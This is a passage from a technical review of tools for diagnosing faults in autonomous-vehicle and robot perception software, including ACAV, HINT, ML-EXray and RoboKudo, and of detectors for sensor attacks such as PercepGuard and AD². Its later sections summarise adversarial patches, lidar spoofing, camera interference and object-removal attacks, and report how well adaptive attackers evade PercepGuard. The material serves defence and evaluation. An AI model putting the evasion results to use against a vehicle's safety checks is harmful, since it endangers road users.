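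This figure is less impressive than it looks, because ACAV would have reached 94 percent by recognising only skidding. All the accidents happened in rain or snow, and ACAV reported "vehicle out of control" in every one of the 103. The other events are more informative: wrong motion planning in 67 recordings, wrong trajectory prediction in 51, wrong priority prediction in 26 and wrong behavioural planning in 17. The researchers checked these by replaying the recordings, but nobody had independently established the causes beforehand.

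To test ACAV on accidents with known causes, the researchers put eight different faults into Apollo, one at a time, and collected 1,206 accidents. ACAV correctly assessed 96 percent of the 281 accidents from versions with prediction faults and 86 percent of the 925 from versions with planning faults.

The faults were fairly crude. One made the prediction module label every detected road user "ignore". ACAV got all 155 of these accidents right, but it starts by checking whether a road user has that label. It did worst on a fault that made the car follow vehicles that were about to stop, getting 78 percent correct. In 105 of its 142 misses, it had identified causal events closely related to the injected fault.

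In this experiment, the main cause was the event that lasted much longer than the others. Identifying the cause by its duration suits a permanent software defect, but it may fail for a brief error with lasting consequences. In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi misjudged the pedestrian's position for a fraction of a second around the impact, and drove on as a result.

### From a failed overtake to the source code

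HINT also handles traffic violations and unfinished journeys. The example in its paper is a real Apollo bug, in which the car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. Apollo's prediction module had wrongly indicated that the other vehicle might get in the way. Tracing the fault to this module still leaves more than 29,000 lines of code to search.

HINT starts by diagnosing the failure from the runtime trace. It puts the modules' messages in time order and, for each rule, computes a number that turns negative when the car breaks the rule. For a rule that the car must keep at least 2 metres from others, this could be the measured gap minus 2. The failure occurred during the interval when the number is negative. HINT also draws the road and the vehicles' paths from above, and a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) summarises the scene.

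The language model then proposes modules that might be at fault and runs a prepared check on each. HINT distinguishes source faults from effects passed on by another module, reactions to earlier errors and unrelated anomalies. In the overtaking example, this distinction is necessary because planning also behaved oddly, but its decision to follow made sense given the wrong prediction.

In the second step, HINT narrows down the code to examine. It starts from the functions that receive the faulty module's messages, uses configuration files to find the tasks that can run next, and removes tasks that don't fit the recorded situation.

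In the third step, HINT compares design with implementation. One language-model process describes what each remaining task should do, using only the documentation. Another describes what the code does, without access to the documentation. Both use the same four headings: the task's goal, the conditions under which it applies, its safety constraints and its assumptions about the surroundings.

The table applies ACAV's comparison and HINT's three steps to the failed overtake. ACAV itself would not have analysed this recording, because there was no collision, but comparing predicted with later motion exposes the same error.

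| Step | Fields or other material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the failure | Time, the car's position and speed, destination, map | The car stays behind a vehicle it could pass |
| Compare prediction with later motion, as in ACAV | Object ID, predicted path, later positions | The predicted movement never happens |
| Trace the error to a module, as in HINT | Detected position and speed, predicted path, driving decision, planned path | If the detected motion is right, the error starts in prediction |
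| Restrict the code | Software version, configuration, recorded situation | The prediction tasks that could have run |
| Compare design with implementation | Documentation and source code | A filter removes too many candidate paths |

The filter was meant to stop Apollo from expecting nearby vehicles to change lanes, because that expectation would have made the car too cautious. But it removed every candidate path for a vehicle that was too close, including paths that stayed in the lane. Later functions then chose a wrong path from those that remained. The fix added one condition, so the filter removes a path only if that path changes to the left or right lane.

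HINT ranks the tasks with a score, *S* = *p* + (*V* − *p*) × *D* × *C*. Here *V* is the largest mismatch under any of the four headings, weighted by importance, and *p* is 1 divided by the number of candidate tasks. *D* measures how well the documentation supports the description of the design, and *C* is the share of relevant code that HINT examined.

With ten candidates, a mismatch of 0.9, *D* of 0.8 and *C* of 0.9, the score is 0.68. If poor documentation lowers *D* to 0.2, the score falls to 0.24. HINT discards tasks that score below 0.3, so it would discard this one even if it contained the fault. The threshold reduces false alarms, but faults may well be most common in badly documented code.

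When the documentation gives no exact limit, HINT can infer one partly from the failure itself. The description of the design then depends partly on the behaviour it is meant to help judge.

### How often HINT found the right code

The benchmark consists of 63 injected faults (25 in planning and 19 each in prediction and control) and nine historical Apollo bugs. The researchers kept a case only if the correct version of Apollo passed the test and the faulty version failed. They ran each case at least three times. The failure had to appear within five seconds of the behaviour that triggered it, so the benchmark excludes errors with slower effects.

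HINT identified the module responsible for a failure more accurately than ACAV or a set of rules that attributes the failure to any module with abnormal output. It identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. ACAV was partly competitive on collisions, but it was not designed for the other failures.

For the complete task, the researchers mainly compared HINT with Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic. They gave Claude Code the failure record, the documentation and the code, and in one version also HINT's prepared checks. The table shows how often each method found the right class, a unit of code that groups related functions.

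| Method | Injected faults: first guess | Injected faults: first five | Real bugs: first guess | Real bugs: first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 42.9% | 66.7% | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Code with HINT's checks | 39.6% | 55.6% | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code | 25.4% | 28.6% | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

HINT's advantage on real bugs is one case on the first guess and two within the first five. For what appears to be the same complete version of HINT, the paper reports four of nine correct first guesses in its comparison with Claude Code but two of nine in its table of ablations (tests with one part of the tool removed). The real bugs came from public code changes, so the language models may have been trained on some of the fixes.

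The ablations suggest that all three steps help. Without the description of the scene, HINT identified the right module for three of the nine real bugs instead of eight. Without the restriction to code that could have run, HINT ranked the right class among its first five for two bugs instead of seven, even though the researchers had supplied the correct module. When one process read the documentation and code together, HINT ranked the right class among its first five for three bugs.

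Diagnosing the module took four steps on average. Without the scene description, it took more than 15, and half the runs exceeded the time limit. The paper does not report the price or total time of an analysis, so a developer cannot tell whether it would be practical to use HINT on every failed test.

### Why perception faults are harder

HINT's benchmark contains no perception faults. The researchers say that to include them, they would need failures they could reproduce and label reliably. The results therefore don't measure how often HINT would find a faulty detector.

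Accuracy may be lower because HINT's final step looks for code that doesn't do what its designers intended. If a neural network misses a pedestrian because similar people were rare in its training data, the defect is in the network's weights, and the code may be exactly as intended. Comparing code with its intended behavior is more promising for the ordinary code around the network. In the invented record at the start, for example, fusion may have accepted an old image without checking its age, and documentation that sets a maximum age would reveal the mismatch.

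ACAV has no category for perception errors and treats the recorded motion of other road users as their true motion. If the detector never found a pedestrian, the later frames have no positions for her either. If it found her late, the earlier frames contain no predicted path for her, and ACAV could classify the late detection as a prediction error. An engineer would need the images to tell the two errors apart.

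### The first abnormal output and the faulty module

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the Tempe crash to show why an abnormal output is weak evidence of where the error began. The system predicted Elaine Herzberg's path incorrectly, but the prediction module may have been at fault or may have received the wrong object class from perception.

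Their method tests such explanations by changing one module and running the scenario again. The simulator has the true position and future motion of every object, so it can replace the output of perception or prediction with the correct answer. If perfect perception prevents the crash, the crash depended on perception errors. No perfect planner exists, so the method first replaces all the other modules and attributes the violation to planning if it still occurs. Otherwise, it tests the other modules one at a time. For perception, prediction, control and positioning, it then searches for the last moment when correct output would have prevented the violation.

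Wan and colleagues report that the method identified the right module in every case and the right message in more than 98 percent, within 20 minutes. The method provides stronger causal evidence than ACAV and can cover perception. But it requires a simulation of the whole scenario, which engineers already have for a simulated test but must build for a road crash.

The result can also depend on the order of the tests. The method tests perception before prediction and stops at the first module whose replacement prevents the violation. In Tempe, perfect perception would probably have prevented the crash by keeping Herzberg's class constant. The method would attribute the crash to perception and never test prediction, even though the rule that discarded her tracking history was an obvious defect.

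When Wan and colleagues ran the same scenario twice, the planning module ran at different times and positions, so they could not match messages between the runs one to one. Instead, they grouped messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration, and treated those in the same group as equivalent.

A single rerun without a crash is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the unmodified software crashes in 70 percent of reruns. After a change that has no effect, one rerun will still avoid a crash 30 percent of the time, but five reruns in a row will all do so only about 0.2 percent of the time. Engineers should first repeat the original scenario several times to find out how often it fails. Investigators should do the same when they use replay to examine a suspected attack.

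### Injected faults and real incidents

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their injected faults do not reflect real ones. Their results are mixed on whether injected faults are easier to find. When the researchers supplied the correct module, Claude Code's first guess was the right class for 57 percent of injected faults but only one of nine real bugs. HINT's first guess was right for 46 percent of injected faults and five of the nine real bugs.

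In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied 12 incidents, all real, from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several language-model agents analysed each recording with different methods, without rerunning the incident, and the system ranked explanations higher if more than one agent had reached them. In ten incidents, its top three explanations included a file that engineers had changed in the actual repair, compared with eight for a single agent. The median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

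Two Volvo engineers who knew the repairs then judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, and the other did so in four. In three incidents, the system had found the right file or module but both engineers rejected every explanation, so accuracy in locating code can overstate how well a tool explains a failure.

In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the ramp. The software searched for impassable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched the search off. The person who reported the failure had noticed the excess speed and mistakenly blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations repeated this theory. The larger system found the real cause but ranked it third, because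 only one of its agents had reached it.

Seegers and colleagues also note that their system selects data by looking for anomalies, so it can overlook a missing message or a wrong value within the normal range. Either error may occur when a detector misses a pedestrian.

### A comparison with traces of AI agents

Similar difficulties arise with AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan tasks, call software tools and delegate work to one another. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five such systems and used five language models to diagnose the traces. The models' first guess was the right component in 20 to 31 percent of 225 cases. They identified both the component and the type of fault in only 8 to 22 percent.

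These figures are not directly comparable with HINT's eight out of nine. HINT is run after a known failure, chooses among a few modules and uses checks designed for driving software. Zhang and colleagues gave their models general instructions and traces that might contain no fault. They did not test a specialised method or simple rules, either of which might have done better.

The pattern of errors is more relevant to perception. Every model's first three guesses included the right type of fault in at least 23 of 25 cases when a tool returned an explicit error, but in no more than five of 25 when the tool returned altered content in a valid form. A perception fault can also produce output in a valid form, such as a list of objects with a pedestrian missing.

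The researchers then supplied a trace of the same task without the fault. One model became 55 percentage points better at recognising oversized inputs and 35 points better at recognising slow tools, but worse at recognising altered content. Engineers could make this comparison in simulation by running an older version of the driving software, but after a crash on the road they will rarely have a fault-free recording of the same encounter.

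Shortening the traces to one line per step cut the cost of analysing all 275 cases with the strongest model from $16.45 to $1.91 without reducing accuracy. However, when the researchers ran that model again, its first answer changed in 48 percent of cases, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. Anyone using a language model to investigate a single crash should therefore run the analysis several times.

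## Recording inside the model and the pipeline: ML-EXray and RoboKudo

Some perception faults leave every module running and every output in a valid form. These faults often come from the software that converts each camera image into the array of numbers the neural network expects. If the conversion is wrong, the network still produces boxes, classes and scores, but they are worse.

ML-EXray, a tool for networks on phones and other small devices, looks for faults by recording what happens inside the network. RoboKudo, a perception framework for robots, records which vision methods a robot used and why.

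### Faults that raise no error

An image-recognition app has to extract the colour channels, shrink the image and convert the colour values to the range its network requires. Both the range and the channel order vary between networks. MobileNet, a small image classifier, takes red, green and blue values in that order, scaled from −1 to 1. VGG takes blue first, and DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1. If a developer replaces one of these networks with another and keeps the old conversion code, the new network gets values in the wrong order or range, but the app doesn't crash because the array still has the right shape.

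Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, measured the damage by putting one error at a time into several image classifiers.

| Error | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different method of shrinking the image | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Values scaled from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Two object detectors lost less, up to 4 percent when the colours were swapped or the scaling was wrong. A loss that small would be easy to miss on the road, where frames have no correct labels to check against.

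Compression is another source of silent faults. Developers often convert a network's 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers so that it runs faster, which is called quantisation. In its simplest form, a value *x* becomes

*q* = 255 × (*x* − min) / (max − min),

rounded to a whole number. The developers estimate min and max from sample data. One extreme value in the sample stretches the range until ordinary values become hard to tell apart. If the sample is too narrow, larger values in real use all end up at 255.

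The final detections are poor evidence of either fault. A wrongly scaled image reaches the network as a washed-out one, and the network can still recognise much of what is in it. A lower score could equally come from a dirty lens, and the score might stay high because the network computes it from the same wrong numbers.

Even when people measure a loss of accuracy, they can blame the wrong cause. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a network trained on hospital scans on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. The network's measurements were off by 49 millimetres on average when the images were squeezed to fit it, but by only 17 when the same images kept their proportions and were padded at the edges. Someone who had tried only squeezing would have blamed the probe for an error about three times too large. The network still did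 much worse on the probe's images than on the hospital's, so there were two problems, which the average error alone could not separate.

### Finding the first layer that differs

ML-EXray stores the network's inputs and outputs, its timing and memory use, and readings from other sensors, such as the phone's orientation. If accuracy is lower than expected, it also stores the output of every layer. It then runs the same data on a workstation through a reference pipeline known to be correct and compares the two pipelines at each step.

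For each layer, the tool calculates the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of values and divides it by the range of the layer's output. A jump in this number suggests that something went wrong at that layer. If the inputs to the network already differ, the fault is in the preprocessing.

In this invented example, three pixels have the values 51, 102 and 204. The network should receive them scaled to between −1 and 1. Layer 1 doubles each number. Layer 2 adds 1 and replaces negative results with zero. One faulty version scales the pixels to between 0 and 1. The other scales them correctly, but its developers compressed layer 2 with a range of 0 to 1, so anything larger comes out as 1. The normalised error, in brackets, is calculated using the range in the correct pipeline.

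| Point of comparison | Correct pipeline | Wrong scaling | Wrong compression range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network input | −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 (0.49) | −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 (0) |
| Layer 1 | −1.2, −0.4, 1.2 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 (0.49) | −1.2, −0.4, 1.2 (0) |
| Layer 2 | 0, 0.6, 2.2 | 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 (0.50) | 0, 0.6, 1.0 (0.31) |

The scaling error appears at the first comparison and the compression error only at layer 2. If the largest of the three final numbers decided the class, all three pipelines would give the same answer for this image, so the predicted class would reveal neither fault. An engineer who compared only layer 2 would find both faults but might blame layer 2 for the bad scaling. An early fault can also hide a later one, so it makes sense to fix the cause of the first divergence and run the comparison again.

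The comparison shows where an error occurs but not what caused it, so ML-EXray also uses short checks, each testing a suspected cause. If the device's input differs from the reference, one check swaps the red and blue channels in the device's version and compares again. If the two now match, the channels were in the wrong order.

### What ML-EXray found, and what it cost

The most convincing results are two bugs in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones. It has a fast version of each operation and a slow, simple one for debugging. With the fast version, a compressed MobileNet v2 produced useless output, and the error jumped at the second layer, which filters each channel separately. With the simple version, the error stayed below 10 percent in every layer and the network worked almost normally, which pointed to the fast code for the second layer's operation. A compressed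 MobileNet v3 had zero accuracy even with the simple version, and its error peaked at the layers that average over regions of the image. According to Qiu and colleagues, the bugs were new, and TensorFlow's developers planned to fix them.

The researchers also report that fixing faults restored up to 30 percent of accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the tool, because much of it comes from preprocessing errors that they introduced themselves and wrote checks for. They based these errors on ones that engineers in industry had described, but they did not test whether ML-EXray helped developers find unknown faults faster. With ML-EXray, a check for compression faults took 13 lines of code instead of 265.

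Basic logging took little time or storage. On a Pixel 4 phone, it raised the time per frame from 16.7 to 19.1 milliseconds with the graphics processor and from 128.2 to 129.6 milliseconds without it. The logs took up 0.41 kilobytes per frame, or about 15 megabytes an hour at ten frames a second. These figures are for one network on a phone, and a whole robot runs many more programs.

Storing every layer's output took 14 to 114 seconds, depending on the network, and produced 44 to 478 megabytes. A moving car could not do this continuously, but engineers could do it afterwards for a few chosen frames if the car had kept the camera image and the exact array the network received. The array takes about 150 kilobytes for a colour input of 224 by 224 pixels at one byte per value. Without the array, engineers could rerun the preprocessing code on the image but could not confirm that it had produced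 the same numbers during the drive.

Timing has to be measured on the device itself, because a phone emulator on an ordinary computer gave quite different results. Compression cut MobileNet v2's total time from 136 to 98 milliseconds, but the time for padding, a minor operation, rose from 1.6 to 18.7 milliseconds.

### Later tools

Layer comparison has since become part of ordinary development software. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system for running neural networks on phones, glasses and microcontrollers. While a network runs, the system can record timing, memory use and optionally intermediate values. A second file links these records to the original source code, and developers can compare the intermediate values with those from a reference model. The paper does not measure how often developers find the right fault this way.

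Research on language models offers better evidence. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool on 17 real bugs in two programs that run these models on servers. One bug had lowered a model's score on a standard test by nearly 30 percent without producing an error message, and developers had spent months on wrong explanations.

Ekka also improves on the measure of error. Low-precision arithmetic causes small differences even in correct code, and ML-EXray has no general rule for how large a difference should be before it counts as a bug. Ekka runs the reference at both low and full precision and computes

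*R* = (distance of the tested output from the full-precision reference) / (distance of the low-precision reference from it).

If rounding moves the reference by 0.02 and the tested output is off by 0.024, *R* is 1.2, and rounding could explain the difference. If the output is off by 0.2, *R* is 10. Ekka looks for the first component after which *R* stays above 1.5. In the researchers' measurements, 99 percent of correct components had an *R* below about 1.4, while the faulty ones had values from 3.1 to over 1,000.

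A single run lists three suspect components at a cost of about $30, and the faulty component was among them 80 percent of the time. The researchers also report four newly diagnosed bugs that developers confirmed, though one is also in the benchmark. They left out bugs they could not readily reproduce, and say the method is less suitable for hardware faults and for errors that depend on several processes running at once. The late camera image in the invented pedestrian record could be an error of that kind. There are no published results from a vehicle's perception pipeline for any of these three tools.

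### What layer outputs cannot show

Without a reference, a layer's output is thousands of numbers with no known correct values. Qiu and colleagues note that app developers often have to write the reference themselves, without knowing how the original developers prepared the images. If they make the same mistake in both versions, the comparison won't reveal it. In the three-pixel example, a reference that also scaled to the range 0 to 1 would give an error of zero at every layer. ML-EXray therefore comes with references for widely used models, but a company with its own network has to build its own. Some networks avoid part of the problem by including the preprocessing in the model itself.

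The reference has the same learned weights, so if the network was badly trained, both versions will miss the same pedestrians and their outputs will match at every layer. Their outputs will also match for a stop sign with an adversarial sticker on it. Layer comparison can show that the device ran the network as its developers intended, but not that its outputs were correct.

It also cannot find faults that occurred before the recording. In the phone experiments, both pipelines read the same stored images instead of using the camera. But *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 to 17 percent of images got different classifications on different phone models, partly because the phones processed and compressed them differently. A recorder would need the data from before the camera's own processing to catch this, and that data takes more space.

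Differences in layer values may not matter, either. When the researchers changed text to lower case, the values inside one language network changed drastically, but its accuracy at classifying film reviews stayed the same.

### RoboKudo's perception traces

ML-EXray assumes that the developers know which network ran, but a household or laboratory robot may choose among a dozen vision methods for each task. RoboKudo, from the University of Bremen, arranges these methods in a behaviour tree, a diagram of steps in which each method returns "success", "failure" or "running". The tree can run methods in sequence or in parallel, or use a fallback, which tries the next method only if the previous one fails. The methods share a data store that holds the sensor data and everything they have added.

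*Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes the traces this structure makes possible. A trace contains the methods that ran, their order, their intermediate results with confidence scores, and the reasons for choosing one method over another.

Suppose a robot looks for a drinking glass and picks up a salt shaker. Its first method uses depth measurements, which hardly register transparent objects. It labels the shaker "glass" with a score of 0.52, just above the cut-off of 0.5, and returns "success". The next method in the fallback sequence, a detector for transparent objects, therefore never runs. The final result is only "glass, 0.52", and without a trace showing which methods ran, an engineer might spend days retraining the unused detector.

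A recorder has to copy the intermediate results promptly. According to RoboKudo's documentation, each pipeline gets a new data store every time it runs.

Alt and colleagues propose these traces in their 2025 paper but do not test whether the traces help anyone find a fault. They write only that the traces "may increase trust" in the robot, and call this a hypothesis. They refer to a separate paper for an evaluation of the larger system on a sterility-testing task.

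The earlier experiments with RoboKudo don't show whether its traces help engineers find faults. In *An Open and Flexible Robot Perception Framework for Mobile Manipulation Tasks*, Mania, Stelter and colleagues (2024) had a robot pick up objects that a person pointed at, follow the person and put the objects away. It completed 22 of 31 runs. The researchers attribute four failures to handling errors such as dropped objects, three to losing track of the person and two to misjudging where the person was pointing. They do not report using traces to find these causes. A useful test would give engineers failures with known causes, half of them with the trace and half with only the final output, and compare how often they identified the method responsible.

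### Recorded reasons and the actual rule

A recorded reason helps with diagnosis only if it comes from the rule that determined the choice. In a RoboKudo fallback, the second method runs because the first returned "failure" and the second is next in the list. A log entry such as "chosen because it works better on glass" may be the designer's reason for the order of the list. If someone later changes the order without updating the text, the log will contain a false reason every time the fallback runs.

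Alt and colleagues mention low confidence as a reason for switching methods. But a fallback reacts only to the returned status, so some code must first turn a low score into a "failure". A good log entry would record the score, the cut-off, the status and the alternatives that did not run. In the salt shaker case, an engineer would learn much more from "0.52 against a cut-off of 0.5" than from "confidence sufficient".

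RoboKudo makes some choices before the tree runs, when it translates the task into a set of methods. *RoboSherlock* (2019) describes an older robot perception framework that uses explicit rules for this step, including one that checks whether a method can run on the robot's hardware. The software could log the rule it applied and the values it used, and would not need to write a separate explanation.

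Engineers can also test a recorded reason by replaying the selection. If the log records low confidence as the reason for the switch, they can raise the confidence score above the cut-off and replay the selection with everything else unchanged. If the robot still switches, something else determined the choice.

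## Detecting attacks from object tracks and replaying them afterwards: PercepGuard and RVPlayer

The faults described so far were either accidental or planted by researchers to test a tool. In a deliberate attack, every module may work as its developers intended, and the problem is the input.

PercepGuard checks for attacks during the drive by testing whether an object moves the way its label suggests. RVPlayer reruns a robotic vehicle's log after the drive, with something changed each time. Both can show that a particular label, sensor or setting was wrong, but showing that someone caused the error deliberately requires further evidence.

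### What an attack may leave in a log

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They argue that a false measurement does harm only if it survives fusion and the modules after it. In their model, an error must affect several frames before it corrupts a track, although the tracker may then carry the error through frames that the attack missed. An attack that changed how a car drove should therefore usually leave wrong log entries over several frames.

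| Attack | Possible traces in the log | Innocent causes of similar traces |
|---|---|---|
| Altered object, such as a sign with a sticker on it | A visible pattern; a label that doesn't fit the object's shape or motion | Graffiti, dirt, an advertisement with people on it |
| False lidar returns | Points, and perhaps a track, where camera and radar detect nothing | Reflections, spray, exhaust fumes |
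| Interference with a camera | Blur or coloured stripes; disagreement between cameras with overlapping views | Vibration, a loose cable |
| False satellite signal | A position that departs from the one computed from other sensors | Tall buildings that block or reflect the signal |
| Object edited out of the video | A normal-looking image, but a track that ends while other sensors still detect the object | An ordinary missed detection |

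The last attack requires access to the video stream. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) reports tests on video from cameras at a road junction. The edited frames were very similar to the originals, but the number of detections fell substantially. Someone who examined only those frames might find nothing suspicious, so the paper calls for checks over time and between sensors.

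Every trace in the table can also have a cause other than an attack. Zhang and colleagues rate the errors in their review by intensity, and the lowest level includes errors that nobody can tell apart from ordinary faults. An attacker who keeps the error small will probably have less effect on the car but will leave weaker evidence.

The review can also help investigators judge whether a suspected attack was feasible. For example, creating a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar is still difficult, so an attack is a less likely explanation for a phantom that close.

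### A "person" that moves like a car

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) present PercepGuard, which is designed to detect attacks that change the class a perception system assigns to an object. In one dangerous case they describe, a car stops on a highway because it has mistaken the vehicle ahead for a pedestrian.

PercepGuard doesn't examine the image. Its input is the box around the object in each frame, which consists of the centre's horizontal and vertical position, the height and the width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, combines each new box *b* with a summary *g* of the earlier ones:

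*g*ᵢ = *R*(*b*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ₋₁).

A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class. After a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if the most probable class differs from the detector's label. It needs to store only the latest summary, so each frame adds one step of computation.

Suppose a car is following a truck at 40 mph (64 km/h), and a picture on the truck's tailgate makes the detector label the truck "person". The truck's bounding box stays near the centre of the image and hardly changes size. A pedestrian on the pavement would appear near the centre and then move towards the edge as the car approached. If a pedestrian were standing 30 metres ahead in the car's lane, the car would reach them in 1.7 seconds, and their box would grow quickly. The truck's track therefore fits a vehicle much better than a person, and PercepGuard raises an alarm.

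### How often PercepGuard was right

The researchers trained the network on BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos from the United States, using five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. On normal test tracks, it chose the wrong class 5 percent of the time, and each such error would cause a false alarm. In a second experiment, with three classes and videos from the CARLA driving simulator, the error rate was 8 percent.

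They then digitally altered the videos to make a detector label cars as people. Some simulated attackers did not know about PercepGuard, while others knew exactly how it worked and also tried to change the boxes so that the track would look like a person's. The table shows how many of the successful misclassifications PercepGuard detected.

| Data | Attacker knows of PercepGuard | What the attacker can alter | Detected |
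|---|---|---|---|
| Street videos | No | A patch on the car, in three sizes | 99.6–100% |
| Street videos | Yes | A small patch | 98.7% |
| Street videos | Yes | A medium patch | 90.3% |
| Street videos | Yes | A large patch | 85.7% |
| Street videos | Yes | Any part of the scene except the sky | 42.4% |
| Simulation, with speed data | Yes | A large patch | 99.4% |
| Simulation, with speed data | Yes | A large patch and the lidar | 97.9% |
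| Simulation, with speed data | Yes | A large patch and the car's speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Simulation, with speed data | Yes | A large patch, the lidar and the speed sensor | 72.7% |

In the simulated videos, PercepGuard also received the car's own speed and the object's relative speed. A box that stays still could belong to a pedestrian if the car is waiting at a crossing, but not if the car is travelling at 40 mph. An attacker who changes only the box's shape can't remove this contradiction. The car's own speed was more useful than the relative speed, probably because the network could already infer relative speed from changes in the box's size.

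Man and colleagues attribute the rise from about 86 to 99 percent to the speed data. That is plausible, but the two figures also come from different datasets with different numbers of classes, so it is uncertain how much the speed data helped.

To test PercepGuard against physical attacks, the researchers put a screen on the back of a vehicle or projected images onto it, and filmed it from a car behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. People drove both vehicles and the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, so no automated car had to react to the attacks.

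PercepGuard's detection delay is less certain than the paper suggests. It needed about five frames, reported as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the test videos had only five frames a second, so those frames covered about 0.8 seconds. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network might need more frames to recognise them at the higher frame rate. A car at 40 mph travels about 3 metres in 0.17 seconds and 14 metres in 0.8 seconds.

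PercepGuard may also need new training data for each region. When the researchers trained it on simulated drives and tested it on the real videos, the share of normal tracks that set off a false alarm rose to 17 percent. They advise against using a network trained on American roads in the United Kingdom without further training.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

Results from other groups are less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 tracks of cars that a detector had been made to label as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.781. The paper's own defence scored 0.812 to 0.834, but its developers also built the test.

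PercepGuard did much worse against attacks that don't rely on an object being misclassified. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's bounding box slightly so that the system mispredicts its path. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. In *FlyTrap* (2025), PercepGuard detected an average of 2.8 percent of attacks on a camera system that follows a chosen target. This is below the 5 percent false-alarm rate in the original PercepGuard study, so an alarm would be no evidence of this kind of attack.

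These results are consistent with the original ones. If a car keeps the label "car" and moves only a little oddly, its track still fits the label. PercepGuard also can't check an object that the detector misses, because that object has no track.

Another weakness is that the label and the boxes come from the same camera, so one adversarial pattern can affect both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) presents a check for disguised uncrewed boats that measures motion with a separate sensor. An attacker then has to change how the boat moves to make its motion match the label. This design is stronger, but the patterns in the tests made the detector miss the boat and never changed its label, so there was no label to compare with its motion.

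### Checking images without an object list

End-to-end driving systems may not produce the boxes and labels that PercepGuard needs. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) developed a detector that uses only the images from three cameras with overlapping views. It compares the current images with one another and with those taken a twentieth of a second earlier. It then classifies them as normal, blurred by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, striped by electromagnetic interference, or altered by small pixel changes that create false objects.

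The researchers worked entirely in CARLA. They first measured how the attacks affected two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.1-kilometre route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. Continuous blur cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When the attack blurred only one frame in 11, about twice a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser scored 70. Other results were erratic. Interfuser scored 100 under some electromagnetic attacks, compared with 74 without an attack, so one route is a poor basis for ranking the attacks.

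AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. This result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Although the route was new, the simulator and the three kinds of attack were the same as in training, and no attacker tried to evade the detector.

AD² has no class for a malfunction, which is the more serious limitation for an investigator. If a loose cable puts coloured stripes across the image, the detector can only classify the image as normal or report an attack.

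### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

As with the alarms from a diagnostic graph, most attack alarms can be false if attacks are rare. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If 0.1 percent of normal frames cause a false alarm, the car gets 36 false alarms an hour. If it encounters one attack in 10,000 hours of driving and the detector detects it, there will be 360,000 false alarms for each correct one.

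PercepGuard's false-alarm rate of 5 percent is per track, and a car in traffic tracks many objects. The part of BDD100K that the researchers used has about 130,000 objects in just under 18 hours of video, or roughly 7,300 an hour. At 5 percent, that would be about 365 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. The true number might be lower, since some objects leave the camera's view before PercepGuard has enough frames.

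AD² raised no false alarms on its 1,780 normal samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17 percent. When a test of *n* independent samples produces no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. At 10 checks a second, a rate of 0.17 percent would mean about 60 false alarms an hour. Ruling this out would take a much longer test on normal driving.

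One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when the anomaly lasts for two frames. However, a confusing shadow is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If half of the false alarms continue into the next frame, the rate falls only from 36 an hour to 18, whereas it would fall to about one every 28 hours if false alarms in successive frames were independent.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) suggests basing the minimum duration of an anomaly on the tracker. A tracker keeps an object for a set number of frames after the detector loses it, so the method ignores any anomaly too short to make the tracker delete the object. This suits a pipeline with a tracker, but it could fail with the end-to-end systems in CARLA, where blurring one frame in 11 was enough to lower the driving score. A rule that required two abnormal frames in a row would have missed that attack.

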